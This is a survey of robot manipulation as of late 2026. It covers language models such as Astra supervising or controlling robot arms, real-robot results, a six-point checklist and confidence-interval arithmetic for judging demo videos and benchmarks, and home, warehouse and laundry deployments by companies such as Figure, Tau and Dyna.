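A language model can also supervise a policy trained to control robots. In July, Berman and colleagues tested several language models, most of them versions of Anthropic's Claude, on 40 simulated household tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose each movement themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better when they supervised one such policy, MolmoAct, and accepted or changed each movement it proposed.

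But every model supervising MolmoAct did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the supervising models sometimes overrode movements that would have worked. Supervision helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete by itself, where the strongest models recovered some of the failures.

Much of the trouble with direct control came from judging distance. Berman and colleagues let the models move a small red marker around the gripper camera's picture to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. With the marker, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Zhou and colleagues found that depth information also helped Astra, whose success rate on four difficult tasks rose from 47.5% with ordinary pictures to 67.5% with a depth map.

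Language models have since improved enough to change how useful their supervision is. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the Galbot Team had Astra review movements from a version of π0.5 that had trained on those tasks. The pair succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48%), compared with 13 (26%) for Astra alone and about 16% for π0.5 alone in published results. π0.5 supplied 86% of the movements, and Astra stepped in to pick the right target or fix a bad approach. On RoboLab, where π0.5 had no relevant training, the pair did slightly worse than Astra alone, with 46 successes to Astra's 49.

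The split is even clearer with many-fingered hands. On ten simulated tasks, scored out of 100 with partial credit, Astra alone averaged 17, π0.5 alone 44, and the two together 62. Astra often closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away.

### Results on real robots

Tests on real arms are smaller and show worse results. Zhang and colleagues meant to run RoboDojo's official real-world tests with Astra but stopped after it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. In the 33 attempts they kept, the robot fully succeeded once, at stacking bowls, and failed all three attempts to insert a charger. These attempts are left over from an unfinished test and can't give a reliable success rate, but the damage is informative because crashes in a simulator don't break equipment.

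Zhou and colleagues report that Astra had a 40% success rate on real robots without demonstrations. Astra was reliable at simple picking and placing but failed some of the more constrained tasks every time. Repeated corrections could stretch an attempt to about 20 minutes. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), Astra controlled two real arms by sending one to three seconds of movement at a time. The researchers judged it a capable planner whose weaknesses were physical, and found that demonstrations helped it less than they helped π0.5.

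Yu and colleagues show most clearly which kinds of task cause failures. In their tests, Astra did well when it only had to place or align an object, and failed whenever it had to let go and grip again while controlling force, as with the nut. It lined up a charger's prongs with a socket, without pushing them in, in all three real attempts. Tasks that require the right force within one steady grip, such as opening a drawer, were of intermediate difficulty. Astra succeeded in 10 of 21 real attempts at those, and could not pull the cap off a marker pen in any of three.

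In those trials, the arms had no force sensors, and Astra could set only how wide the gripper opened, not how hard it squeezed. Astra had to infer from pictures whether it was pushing too hard.

None of these groups tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The most recent Claude model in Chu and colleagues' comparison, Fable 5.1, completed 75.0% of the longest LIBERO-PRO tasks, compared with 72.5% for Opus 5 and 69.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Given the jump between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, these scores could soon be out of date.

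### Does general reasoning carry over to physical work?

An optimist can read these results as evidence that progress in general reasoning carries over to physical work. GPT-6 Astra outperformed 40 policies that companies and laboratories had built specifically for robots, without training on the tasks. On this view, robots will improve at roughly the pace of language models, and the shortage of robot recordings matters less than most roboticists think.

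A sceptic would answer that the models supply the planning but don't help with physical contact, so a robot with a better plan will still fail if it can't push a tube into a rack. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, success on RoboDojo's open-ended instructions rose from 3% to 31%, but on precision tasks it rose only from 0% to 4%.

The two views make different predictions about the lamp. If reasoning carries over, a newer model should get better at inserting the plug even with the same robot and sensors. If the model supplies only planning, it will find the socket, choose the right plug and work out that the lamp is dark because the switch on the cord is off, but someone else will have to solve the insertion problem.

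The evidence on plugging in a lamp is more encouraging than RoboDojo's score of zero on the charger task suggests. The same model inserted every power plug in tests by Shan and colleagues, where it had force and touch readings and a controller that limited the force. In a simulated test, Zhou and colleagues also found that adding the measured forces as text raised Astra's success on five touch-dependent tasks from 14% to 50%. Showing it the raw images from the touch sensors raised success only to 30%.

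A language model can reason through some contact tasks if it receives the forces as numbers. Insertion suits this method because the plug can rest against the wall plate while the model works out the next move. The plug did go in, though a sceptic could fairly object that the controller, not the model, managed the force from moment to moment.

Using a wrench is harder on both views. If reasoning carries over, a model should choose the right size of wrench, write a program that pulls until the force sensor shows enough torque, and check that the jaws are seated before each pull. If it doesn't, the model will plan the job correctly but the robot will still lose its grip on the handle halfway through the swing. The evidence so far fits the sceptical view better, since Astra failed every task in which Yu and colleagues required it to release and regrip under load. But those robots had simple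 grippers and no force sensors, so the failures don't show whether reasoning is the missing part.

Running GPT-6.2 Astra through RoboDojo with the same interface would be an easy way to learn more. If the precision score rises along with the others, that would strengthen the case for carry-over. If only the open-ended and generalization scores rise, forecasters should expect better planners, but they shouldn't expect robots to be able to use a wrench much sooner.

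## How to judge a demo video or a benchmark score

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra got very different results on two robot tests. The robotics company XDOF runs Ember-0 on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November, has ten scenes from working life, such as making milk tea and running a till. According to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation there.

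A demo video or benchmark score means little unless the reader knows what the robot had to do and how the testers scored it. Six checks catch most of the ways either one can mislead.

### Six checks

1. Was the robot autonomous? If a person was steering, the video shows what the hardware and the operator can do, and a viewer wrongly credits the policy. Partial help counts too. π0.7 did much better with the air fryer when a person talked it through each step, and in the T-handle wrench trials a person supplied every motion.
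2. At what speed does the video play, and does it have cuts? Faster playback makes a slow robot look practical. GPT-6 Astra needed more than six minutes on average to insert a plug, which would take about 20 seconds at twenty times normal speed. A cut can hide a dropped plug, or a hand that puts it back.
3. How many attempts did the developer make, and how many failed? Without both numbers, a viewer can mistake a lucky attempt for a reliable skill.
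4. Did the training data include these objects and this room? If so, the robot may have memorised the set-up, and its success is weak evidence about any other home. NVIDIA makes this point about simulations, where developers often train and test a policy in the same scenes. Some testers are open about the problem. The makers of PhAIL, a test on real robots, state that every test item also appears in the training data.
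5. Who reset the scene, and who stepped in when the robot got stuck? A viewer who doesn't ask may picture a robot that can work alone. After each attempt at a lamp, somebody has to unplug it and lay the cord out again. O’Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, blames the cost of such resets for two bad habits, relying on simulators that gloss over friction and writing up only the successful grasps.
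6. What counted as success? Partial credit can make an unfinished job look nearly done. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, gave a robot one point for picking up a spray can, one for aiming it at a plant and one for pressing the trigger. A robot that never wet the plant could therefore score 67%.

The sixth check also matters for current language models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra 71.0 out of 100 for controlling a simulated humanoid, but the model fully succeeded in only 61 of its 100 attempts. An average over tasks can also hide complete failure on one of them. Every model in that test walked the robot to its goal in every attempt, and most usually played the whole tune on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts between them, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher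 rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

### How much a number of trials can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in plugging in a lamp on 5% of attempts. If a company films 45 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%, so the company has about a 90% chance of getting at least one video of a success. That video would look the same as one from a robot that never fails.

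Counting every attempt solves this problem, but a small count still leaves a lot of room for luck. In ContactBench, π0.5 plugged in the charger six times out of 30, or 20%. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the count reasonably well. A common choice is the Wilson interval, whose two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

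Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.2 and n = 30, this becomes

(0.264 ± 0.157) ÷ 1.128

so the interval runs from about 10% to 37%. Reactive Diffusion Policy, which succeeded four times out of 30, has an interval from 5% to 30%, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

Many real-robot tests use even fewer trials. PRM-as-a-Judge, a project that re-scores RoboChallenge results from the public videos, says in its *Leaderboard* that RoboChallenge gives each policy ten attempts per task. RoboChallenge lets laboratories compare policies on shared robots. If a policy succeeds in five of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 24% to 76%. That range is nearly useless for judging one task, though an average over many tasks is steadier.

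When every attempt succeeds, the lower end of the interval simplifies to n ÷ (n + 3.84). Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and 30 out of 30 with a rate as low as 89%. GEN-1 packed 1,800 blocks in a row without a failure, which supports a failure rate below about one in 470. To show that a robot meets the level 5 standard of one failure in 3,600 jobs, a developer would need about 13,800 jobs in a row without a failure, which would take almost two years at twenty jobs a day.

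The formula accounts only for chance variation between trials. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports that a real two-armed robot succeeded in 92.1% of trials across eight tasks when it ran programs that the language model had written beforehand. The confidence interval is 88% to 95%, but it applies only to those tasks on that robot and doesn't account for changes such as a different kitchen.

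People can also bias a count without meaning to, for instance by placing the plug in a slightly easier position for the policy they built. Wang and colleagues guard against this by shuffling the attempts and hiding from the operator which policy is running.

### The robot Olympics

Benjie Holson's household test is a good case for all six checks because its rules are public and the best-known entrant published its failures. In September 2025, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set fifteen chores in five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work), with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each. To win a medal, a developer had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the chore autonomously. The robot was allowed up to ten times as long as Holson took.

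Those rules settle the first two checks but not the third, because one good attempt is enough to win a medal. A medal on its own is therefore level 1 evidence.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt at the chores three months later. The company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 on demonstrations, with under nine hours of data for most chores. It claimed gold for going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan, and silver for turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* counts 11 of the 15 chores as done.

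The company reported how often its policies worked, though the rules didn't require it. On average, the policies succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through the task. Someone who saw only the videos wouldn't know that the robots failed about half the time. The text doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

For the fourth check, the company trained the robot on the same chores it tested, and it doesn't claim that the skills carry over to other homes. Holson told Scientific American that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Each step towards handling such changes seems to need about ten times as much data, so days of recording become weeks or months. The result is therefore level 2 evidence.

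The write-up doesn't discuss who reset the scene. Someone presumably had to grease the pan again and put the key back on the table, and a household robot wouldn't have that help.

The last check is the most revealing. In Holson's gold-medal key task, someone drops a keyring holding at least two keys and a keychain into the robot's hand. The robot has to find the right key, line it up, insert it and turn it, all without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table instead. Holson later listed the one-handed version as still unclaimed.

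Holson had also ruled out tools for peeling an orange. The company's gripper couldn't do it without one, so the robot used a tool and the company didn't count the result. The gripper was also too wide to fit inside a dress shirt sleeve. Holson had tentatively asked for a robot that could move around, but the company used a fixed arm for some chores. This is a minor departure because those chores happen in one place.

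Washing the pan raises a different problem, since Holson didn't specify how clean it had to be. Commenters complained that robots in the cleaning tasks were waving a sponge about without cleaning much, so in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* Holson tightened the rules for a second round. After a large ketchup spill, the robot must leave no residue on the counter, and after hammering, the head of the nail must be flush with the wood. These rules describe the state of the object rather than the movement of the robot, which is also the right way to write a forecasting question about lamps or nuts. Holson dropped the rule about normal speed, joking that it was impossible to make robot companies follow it, so viewers have to check the speed of second-round entries themselves.

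Despite these gaps, the attempt is impressive. Holson chose chores that seemed to need new techniques and expected the hardest to take a year or more, but nearly all were completed within three months. Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard model of images and text on the same demonstrations, without the earlier robot training, and that version never completed a chore and averaged 9% progress. The comparison is good evidence that general robot training lets a developer teach a new chore with hours of demonstrations, but weaker evidence that the robot can do chores, because half the attempts failed in familiar conditions.

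### What each kind of benchmark can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many developers use, so it avoids some of the problems with videos. What it can show depends on whether it uses shared objects, shared robots or a simulator.

Physical kits give every laboratory the same objects. Examples are the task boards from NIST (the US standards agency), the object sets of ManipulationNet and the printable outlets of ContactBench. Kits are the best way to measure contact-rich skills, because real parts jam and springs push back. But each laboratory uses its own arm, cameras and training data, so a difference in scores may come from the hardware as much as from the policy.

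Shared real-robot tests remove much of that difference. In RoboArena, volunteers in several laboratories compare pairs of policies on the same type of arm, mostly at picking up objects and putting them elsewhere. Each policy then gets a rating like a chess player's. In June, Jungco (2026) reported in *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking* that Spirit v1.6 had taken first place from a model by Nvidia. The ranking shows which policies are better at moving objects, but even the top one may be unable to push in a plug.

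These tests are also expensive and can be exploited. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a roboticist who ran a competition at Meta, reports that about 60 teams entered the competition's simulated stage and the organisers briefly tried three entries on real robots. It also reports that some teams volunteered as RoboArena judges and then often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. RoboArena now marks models with few results. RoboColosseum, a newer project with Hugging Face, plans to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 robots and to publish every attempt, including the failures. O'Shei thinks the recorded failures will be more valuable than the scores, because curated training data rarely shows a robot how to recover from a slip.

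Simulations make it practical to run thousands of attempts and can repeat a scene exactly. They can rank policies well on simple handling tasks. NVIDIA reports that the ranking from its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlates strongly with RoboArena's. Simulations are much less reliable for tasks that depend on contact. Wang and colleagues found that policies which output each movement relative to the previous one succeeded more than 80% of the time in simulation, but on a real arm the same design jittered on the spot and never completed a task.

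Developers can also wear out a simulated benchmark. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models under the same conditions and tested them on LIBERO, a popular set of household tasks on a table, and on RoboCasa, a set of 24 kitchen tasks:

| Policy | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' model | 97.9% | 50.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 41.4% |
| π0 | 94.4% | 42.4% |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 36.0% |

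All four models score nearly perfectly on LIBERO but fail at least half the time in RoboCasa's kitchens. The LIBERO score no longer separates good policies from mediocre ones, so it is little help on its own, even when a developer reports it truthfully. One reason is that LIBERO keeps its cameras fixed and its workspace small. In an experiment with little training data, policies did slightly better when they described movements relative to the room instead of the gripper, probably because a fixed room makes positions easy to memorise.

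Memorisation can also make a robot seem to understand instructions. *MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from the same simulated scene several times and asked the policy to pick a different object each time. Ten trained policies followed every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 scenes, while choosing objects at random would have succeeded in 16%. A GPT-6 agent managed 88%. The trained policies could pick up the objects, but they tended to go for the ones they were used to. A policy like this still gets full marks when the requested object is the usual one.

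X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark built to avoid these problems. Its 44 tasks involve objects such as hammers, brooms and screws. The company records all training data in one plain virtual booth, then changes the lighting, table and objects for the tests. It also tuned the simulator to match its real arms, so that simulated scores would predict real ones. The correlation between the two is 0.84, which is fairly good (1 would be a perfect match). The company points out that *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has both simulated and real tasks but no such analysis. The best of four trained policies succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those in training and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. The drop was particularly large on fine manipulation.

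*HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, October 2026) is the hardest of these tests for hands with several fingers. It has 66 simulated tasks, and people completed each one in the simulator first, so a low score can't mean that a task is impossible. To succeed, a robot has to release the object and keep it in place where the task requires this, and it can take only about three times as long as a fairly slow human demonstration. On the 50 tasks with training data, the best trained policy succeeded 29.1% of the time. GPT-6, without training on the tasks, managed 5.2%, and on the 16 tasks that nobody had trained for, it managed 1.9%. GPT-6 succeeded at least once on only 12 of the 66 tasks.

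Scores on the skills needed to plug in a lamp or use a wrench are even lower than the low averages. Luo and colleagues describe tool use and close-fitting insertions as nearly unsolved by the trained policies. GPT-6 Astra and the strongest public policies also scored close to zero on RoboDojo's simulated charger task. Many failures in HandsOn came after the robot had grasped the object. For example, a hand closing around a spray trigger or mouse presses it too early, or the robot reaches the goal state and then disturbs it.

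Long chores are hard too, even in simulation. On BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the top-ranked team in November 2025 fully completed 12.4% of the held-out household tasks. Its headline score was higher, at 0.26, because that score also gives credit for partial progress.

### Playground's Robot Intelligence Index

With so many benchmarks, it is tempting to combine them into one number. Playground, a company that rates robot policies, does this with its Robot Intelligence Index, and Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses it to argue that progress sped up sharply in the autumn. The index works like a chess rating. It compares policies that took the same benchmark, and a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring the rival:

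odds = 10^(difference in rating ÷ 400)

π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra has 2,051, so its odds of outscoring π0 on the same benchmark are about 10², or 100 to 1.

By this measure, the best policy's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to 23 November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. The odds had doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Language models now hold the top two places, and nine of the ten highest-rated policies came out in those three months.

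A relative rating can mislead because a poor policy is easy to beat. π0 succeeded in 27 of 420 attempts in one group of RoboLab tasks and 1 of 220 in another, so a policy could do far better and still fail most of the time. Playground also counts the tasks on which the best policy succeeds at least 80% of the time, across five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025. Those tasks made up 17% of the total in August 2025, 25% a year later and 43% in November 2026. Progress on this measure, which doesn't depend on the rating formula, has accelerated.

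The most striking claim concerns precision tasks, the kind that matter most for plugs. Playground found no measurable progress on them between August 2025 and August 2026, and then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds. To see what this could mean for a success rate p, convert it to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiply by 21 and convert back:

- A 2% success rate has odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying by 21 gives 0.429, and 0.429 ÷ 1.429 = 30%.
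- A 10% success rate has odds of 0.111. Multiplying by 21 gives 2.33, and 2.33 ÷ 3.33 = 70%.

So the same 21-fold rise can leave a robot failing seven times in ten or three times in ten, depending on where it started.

Even these figures are probably too high, because they depend on the assumption that the odds of outscoring a rival grow as fast as the odds of success. That is true if each comparison is between single attempts and ties are ignored. If averages are compared, a slightly better policy wins much more often. The odds that a policy with a 30% success rate outscores one with a 20% success rate are 1.7 to 1 when each gets one attempt, but roughly 8 to 1 when each gets 50.

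Playground's own projection also implies that the odds of success on real robots rise more slowly than the index odds. The best language model fully finishes about one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks on RoboDojo, and Playground calculates that it would finish nine in ten within a year at the pace since September. That would be an 81-fold rise in the odds of success, whereas doubling every five weeks for a year would multiply the index odds by more than 1,000. Ember-0 shows a similar gap. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rating rose 317 points, a 6.2-fold rise in odds, while the odds of success on XDOF's real robots rose 2.9-fold.

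Most of the three-month gain came within eight days in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points, a fivefold rise. The rest of the period accounts for a rise of only about twofold. A trend line through so few jumps is unreliable for extrapolation, and policies built specifically for robots have stayed on the slower two-year trend. Luck can't explain the jump, though, because the 95% intervals for the two Astra models on Ember-0 are about 16% to 23% and 37% to 46%, which do not overlap.

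Playground also looked into why the language models improved so quickly. Across 21 of them, models that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points above what its coding scores predict. Playground believes that AI companies have begun to fine-tune their models for robots, though it acknowledges that public results can't settle the cause. If it is right, recent gains are weaker evidence that general reasoning carries over to physical work, because the models were partly trained for it.

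The article acknowledges that most real-robot tasks are still unsolved. On RoboDojo's hardest real-robot tasks, the top language model takes about 30 minutes and $115 in computing charges per completed task. Nearly all of that goes to failed attempts, because the model succeeds only one time in ten. A single attempt takes three minutes and costs about $11.50, so Playground projects a cost of about $12 per completed task if the model reaches nine successes in ten.

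Playground has a commercial interest here, since it offers to evaluate developers' models and benefits if they treat its index as the standard. Robocurve, another start-up that tests robots, openly states this motive on its Y Combinator page, arguing that everyone will come to rely on whoever builds the trusted measure. Playground's interest doesn't make its figures wrong, but it is a reason to put less weight on its headline claim of a ninefold rise than on the rise from 25% to 43% in the share of tasks that the best policy does reliably.

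## Robots at work in homes, warehouses and factories

Customers care less about benchmark scores than about what the work costs and how often a person has to step in. At the end of 2026, robots with arms do paid work in warehouses, laundries and factories. Customers can also hire them for homes, but a person usually steers them remotely.

### Epoch AI's grades

The February survey by Epoch AI is a good place to start because it judges whole tasks and counts only autonomous robots. Its researchers chose 14 tasks that matter economically, need skills with other uses and have enough public evidence to assess. Eleven involve manipulation, and the other three are about getting around, such as delivering food. For each task they took the best robot of any shape and looked at its reliability, speed, cost and transfer. They then gave one of five grades:

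- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have most of the necessary skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
- Production deployment: robots do it commercially, at a profit and to the industry's standards of safety and quality.

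The right-hand column updates the grades with evidence from later in the year.

| Task | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Same |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | Same |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Same |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Close to pilot deployment |
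| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Closer to validated in lab |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Closer to validated in lab |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Possibly validated in lab |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Same |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Same |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Same |
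| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Same |

Four tasks have moved, though none has clearly risen a full grade. The two insertion tasks moved because Shan and colleagues' tests with GPT-6 Astra showed much better transfer than anything Epoch AI could cite in February. But those tests covered only the insertion itself, whereas the PC task requires a robot to wire up a cramped case and get the computer to start.

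The grade for taking out the trash depends on one newspaper report. In February no robot had taken a bag out of an indoor bin or tied a bag closed. Shenzhen Daily's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026) describes a robot that replaced the liners in a customer's bins and carried the trash to the door. The article doesn't say whether anyone was steering the robot, and the grade should rise only if nobody was.

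### Chores without a person steering

Laundry is the chore robots have the longest record of doing. According to Epoch AI, Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its π0.6 model also folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. The robots take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

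*Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, October 2026), by the roboticist Wai-keung Fung, says that no robot can yet reliably do the whole job of laundry, which besides folding includes carrying the basket, sorting the clothes for different programmes, hanging them up and ironing them.

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, has given the most complete demonstration of a robot using a dishwasher. Its robot loads and unloads dishes, adds detergent and starts the machine, taking about 40% longer than a person. It handles plates, bowls and glasses but not forks and knives. When Epoch AI assessed the robot, Figure had not shown it in an unfamiliar kitchen.

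Figure has since produced the best evidence on tidying. In September it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robots had never entered, and had the robots put toys away, make beds and fold towels. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese news article, the robots got no partial credit. They had to put all 13 to 15 toys in the basket, or pull the pillows and duvet up the bed and smooth them. If a person stepped in for safety, the attempt failed. Figure collected no data in the homes, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding were not in the training data for those chores.

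Figure calls this zero-shot, but only the homes and objects were new to the robot. The company had already trained it on all three chores elsewhere.

Figure's robot, running a model called Helix 2.5, succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 61%, but the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the attempts took place in only 30 homes and those in the same home aren't independent. Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, gives success rates of 67% for making beds and 40% for tidying toys. If Figure ran the same number of attempts at each chore, the success rate for towels was about 62%.

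The 40% success rate is less bad than it looks, because a robot that puts away each of 14 toys with 94% reliability clears the whole room only about 42% of the time (0.94¹⁴). That is still far below what an owner would accept.

Many reports of the test led with a sixfold rise in success, from 9% to 56%. The 9% is the score of a version of the same model that Figure trained for comparison, without the general training on recordings of people. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, instead presents the rise as a leap within a month of the company's new spending on data. The comparison is good evidence that the recordings help, and Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that success rose consistently as Figure added more of them. But the comparison doesn't show how fast household robots are improving. A comparison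 with Figure's previous model, Helix 02, which needed data from the place where it would work, is more useful for that. In unfamiliar homes, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much data on the chores.

智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes Figure's videos of the test. In one, the robot clears a room in about a minute and a half. It misses the last item on its first grasp, then tries again from another angle. It takes more than five minutes to fold four towels. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* reports that two Figure humanoids running the older model had earlier reset a bedroom in under two minutes.

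The 30-home test is solid level 4 evidence (success in new places) for three chores, though the company did the counting itself. The robots are also expensive. Epoch AI lists the current humanoid, Figure 03, at $130,000.

### Robots that households can hire

The humanoids that people in San Francisco can book for cleaning are much less autonomous. Tau Robotics, a local start-up, began sending them out in late July. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, told ABC News (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026) that current AI can't fully control a humanoid, so the company has a remote operator for each robot, and AI assists that operator. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the operator decides when to let the robot do a task alone and when to take over.

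An intervention rate means little when a person is watching the robot all the time. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Koch says the robot doesn't know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that people mostly direct it. He thinks vacuuming already works well and that wiping a kitchen counter is doable. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC News he would be very surprised if the robots did anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house.

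Tau had cleaned more than 50 apartments after about a month, according to *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026). Tau admits that its robots are slower and less capable than a human cleaner. In September, each robot cost $30 an hour. Maxam reports that visits now last up to three hours, that Tau usually sends two robots, and that the service has expanded to Los Angeles. At the September rate, a three-hour visit with two robots would cost $180, close to the $175 that Epoch AI gives as the average price of a professional cleaning visit in the United States.

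Tau seems unlikely to make money at that price. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, which is 1,667 hours of work at $30 an hour. If an operator cost $20 an hour, Tau would have $10 an hour left and would need 5,000 hours to recover the $50,000, before paying for the minivan that delivers the robot. But Min reports that Tau also uses the visits to train its AI, recording every session through cameras on the robot's head and wrists. Koch hopes to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029.

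Tau also requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Customers therefore lose the main advantage of a slow household robot, which is that it can work while they are out. The reason for the rule may be that these machines are heavy, can fall over, and may thrash about as they try to get up, as Goldberg warned CBS News.

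Gatsby, another San Francisco company, launched a similar service in May and charges a flat $150 per apartment. KG95's *Who's Ready for a Robot Housekeeper?* (2026) reports that a visit takes about three hours and covers dishes, floors, beds and laundry. The robot does the routine work itself and remote operators help with the rest.

A paid service in Shenzhen sends a human cleaner along with a robot supplied by X Square, which also developed the simulated benchmark with 44 tasks. On a visit described by Shenzhen Daily, the robot put away shoes, toys and books, wiped surfaces and cleaned the cat's litter box. The cleaner handled deep disinfection and talked to the customer, and the two folded the duvet together. Three hours cost 74 yuan (about $10.70), roughly half the price of a cleaner alone. Because of this service, tidying is close to the pilot deployment stage, and it would reach that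 stage if X Square showed that the robot tidies without anyone steering it.

GigaAI, also in China, has put 100 of its SeeLight S1 robots into household testing. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes one that rolled to a counter, fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. It acted on a spoken request, and GigaAI says it doesn't follow a script. But the test took place in a model apartment in Wuhan where the robots had trained for just under a month, so it is level 2 evidence at most. In June the company planned to open trials to real households in the third quarter. Shen and Du also mention users' complaints about robot housekeeping services in general, including that tidying four books could take more than five minutes and folding one garment more than ten.

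NEO, a humanoid robot from 1X, is for sale to households for $20,000, or $500 a month. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in October 2025, the robot did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Morning Brew (2025). For complicated chores, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset would see through the robot's cameras and control its movements.

### Warehouses, laundries and factories

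Robots at work sites do less varied jobs, far more reliably. Vulcan, an Amazon robot, is an arm that takes items out of storage compartments and puts others in. It handles rigid items such as books and bottles, as well as a bag of Skittles, which it mustn't crush. It works about as fast as a person and doesn't need breaks. When it can't handle an item, it alerts a person. It can hardly move from its spot, and it works in a zone that people don't enter.

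Based on interviews with roboticists, Epoch AI estimates that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. It gives the same rating to Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and an employee has to drive it to the right place first.

Dyna Robotics has the best record with soft materials. In three months, its robot folded more than 200,000 towels at a commercial laundry for ten of the laundry's business clients, and 99% passed the quality check. Staff could easily refold the rest, about 22 towels a day. In a separate 24-hour run, a Dyna robot folded more than 850 napkins with 99.4% success and no intervention. Epoch AI estimates that the robot works at about 60% of a person's speed. That seems too high, because the robot averaged about 100 seconds per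 napkin. At 60% of human speed, a person would need about a minute, and most people are faster than that.

Dyna's deployment would rate higher than "validated in lab" if the task were only folding towels, but Epoch AI's laundry task also includes trousers, sweaters and sheets, which a household would expect a robot to fold.

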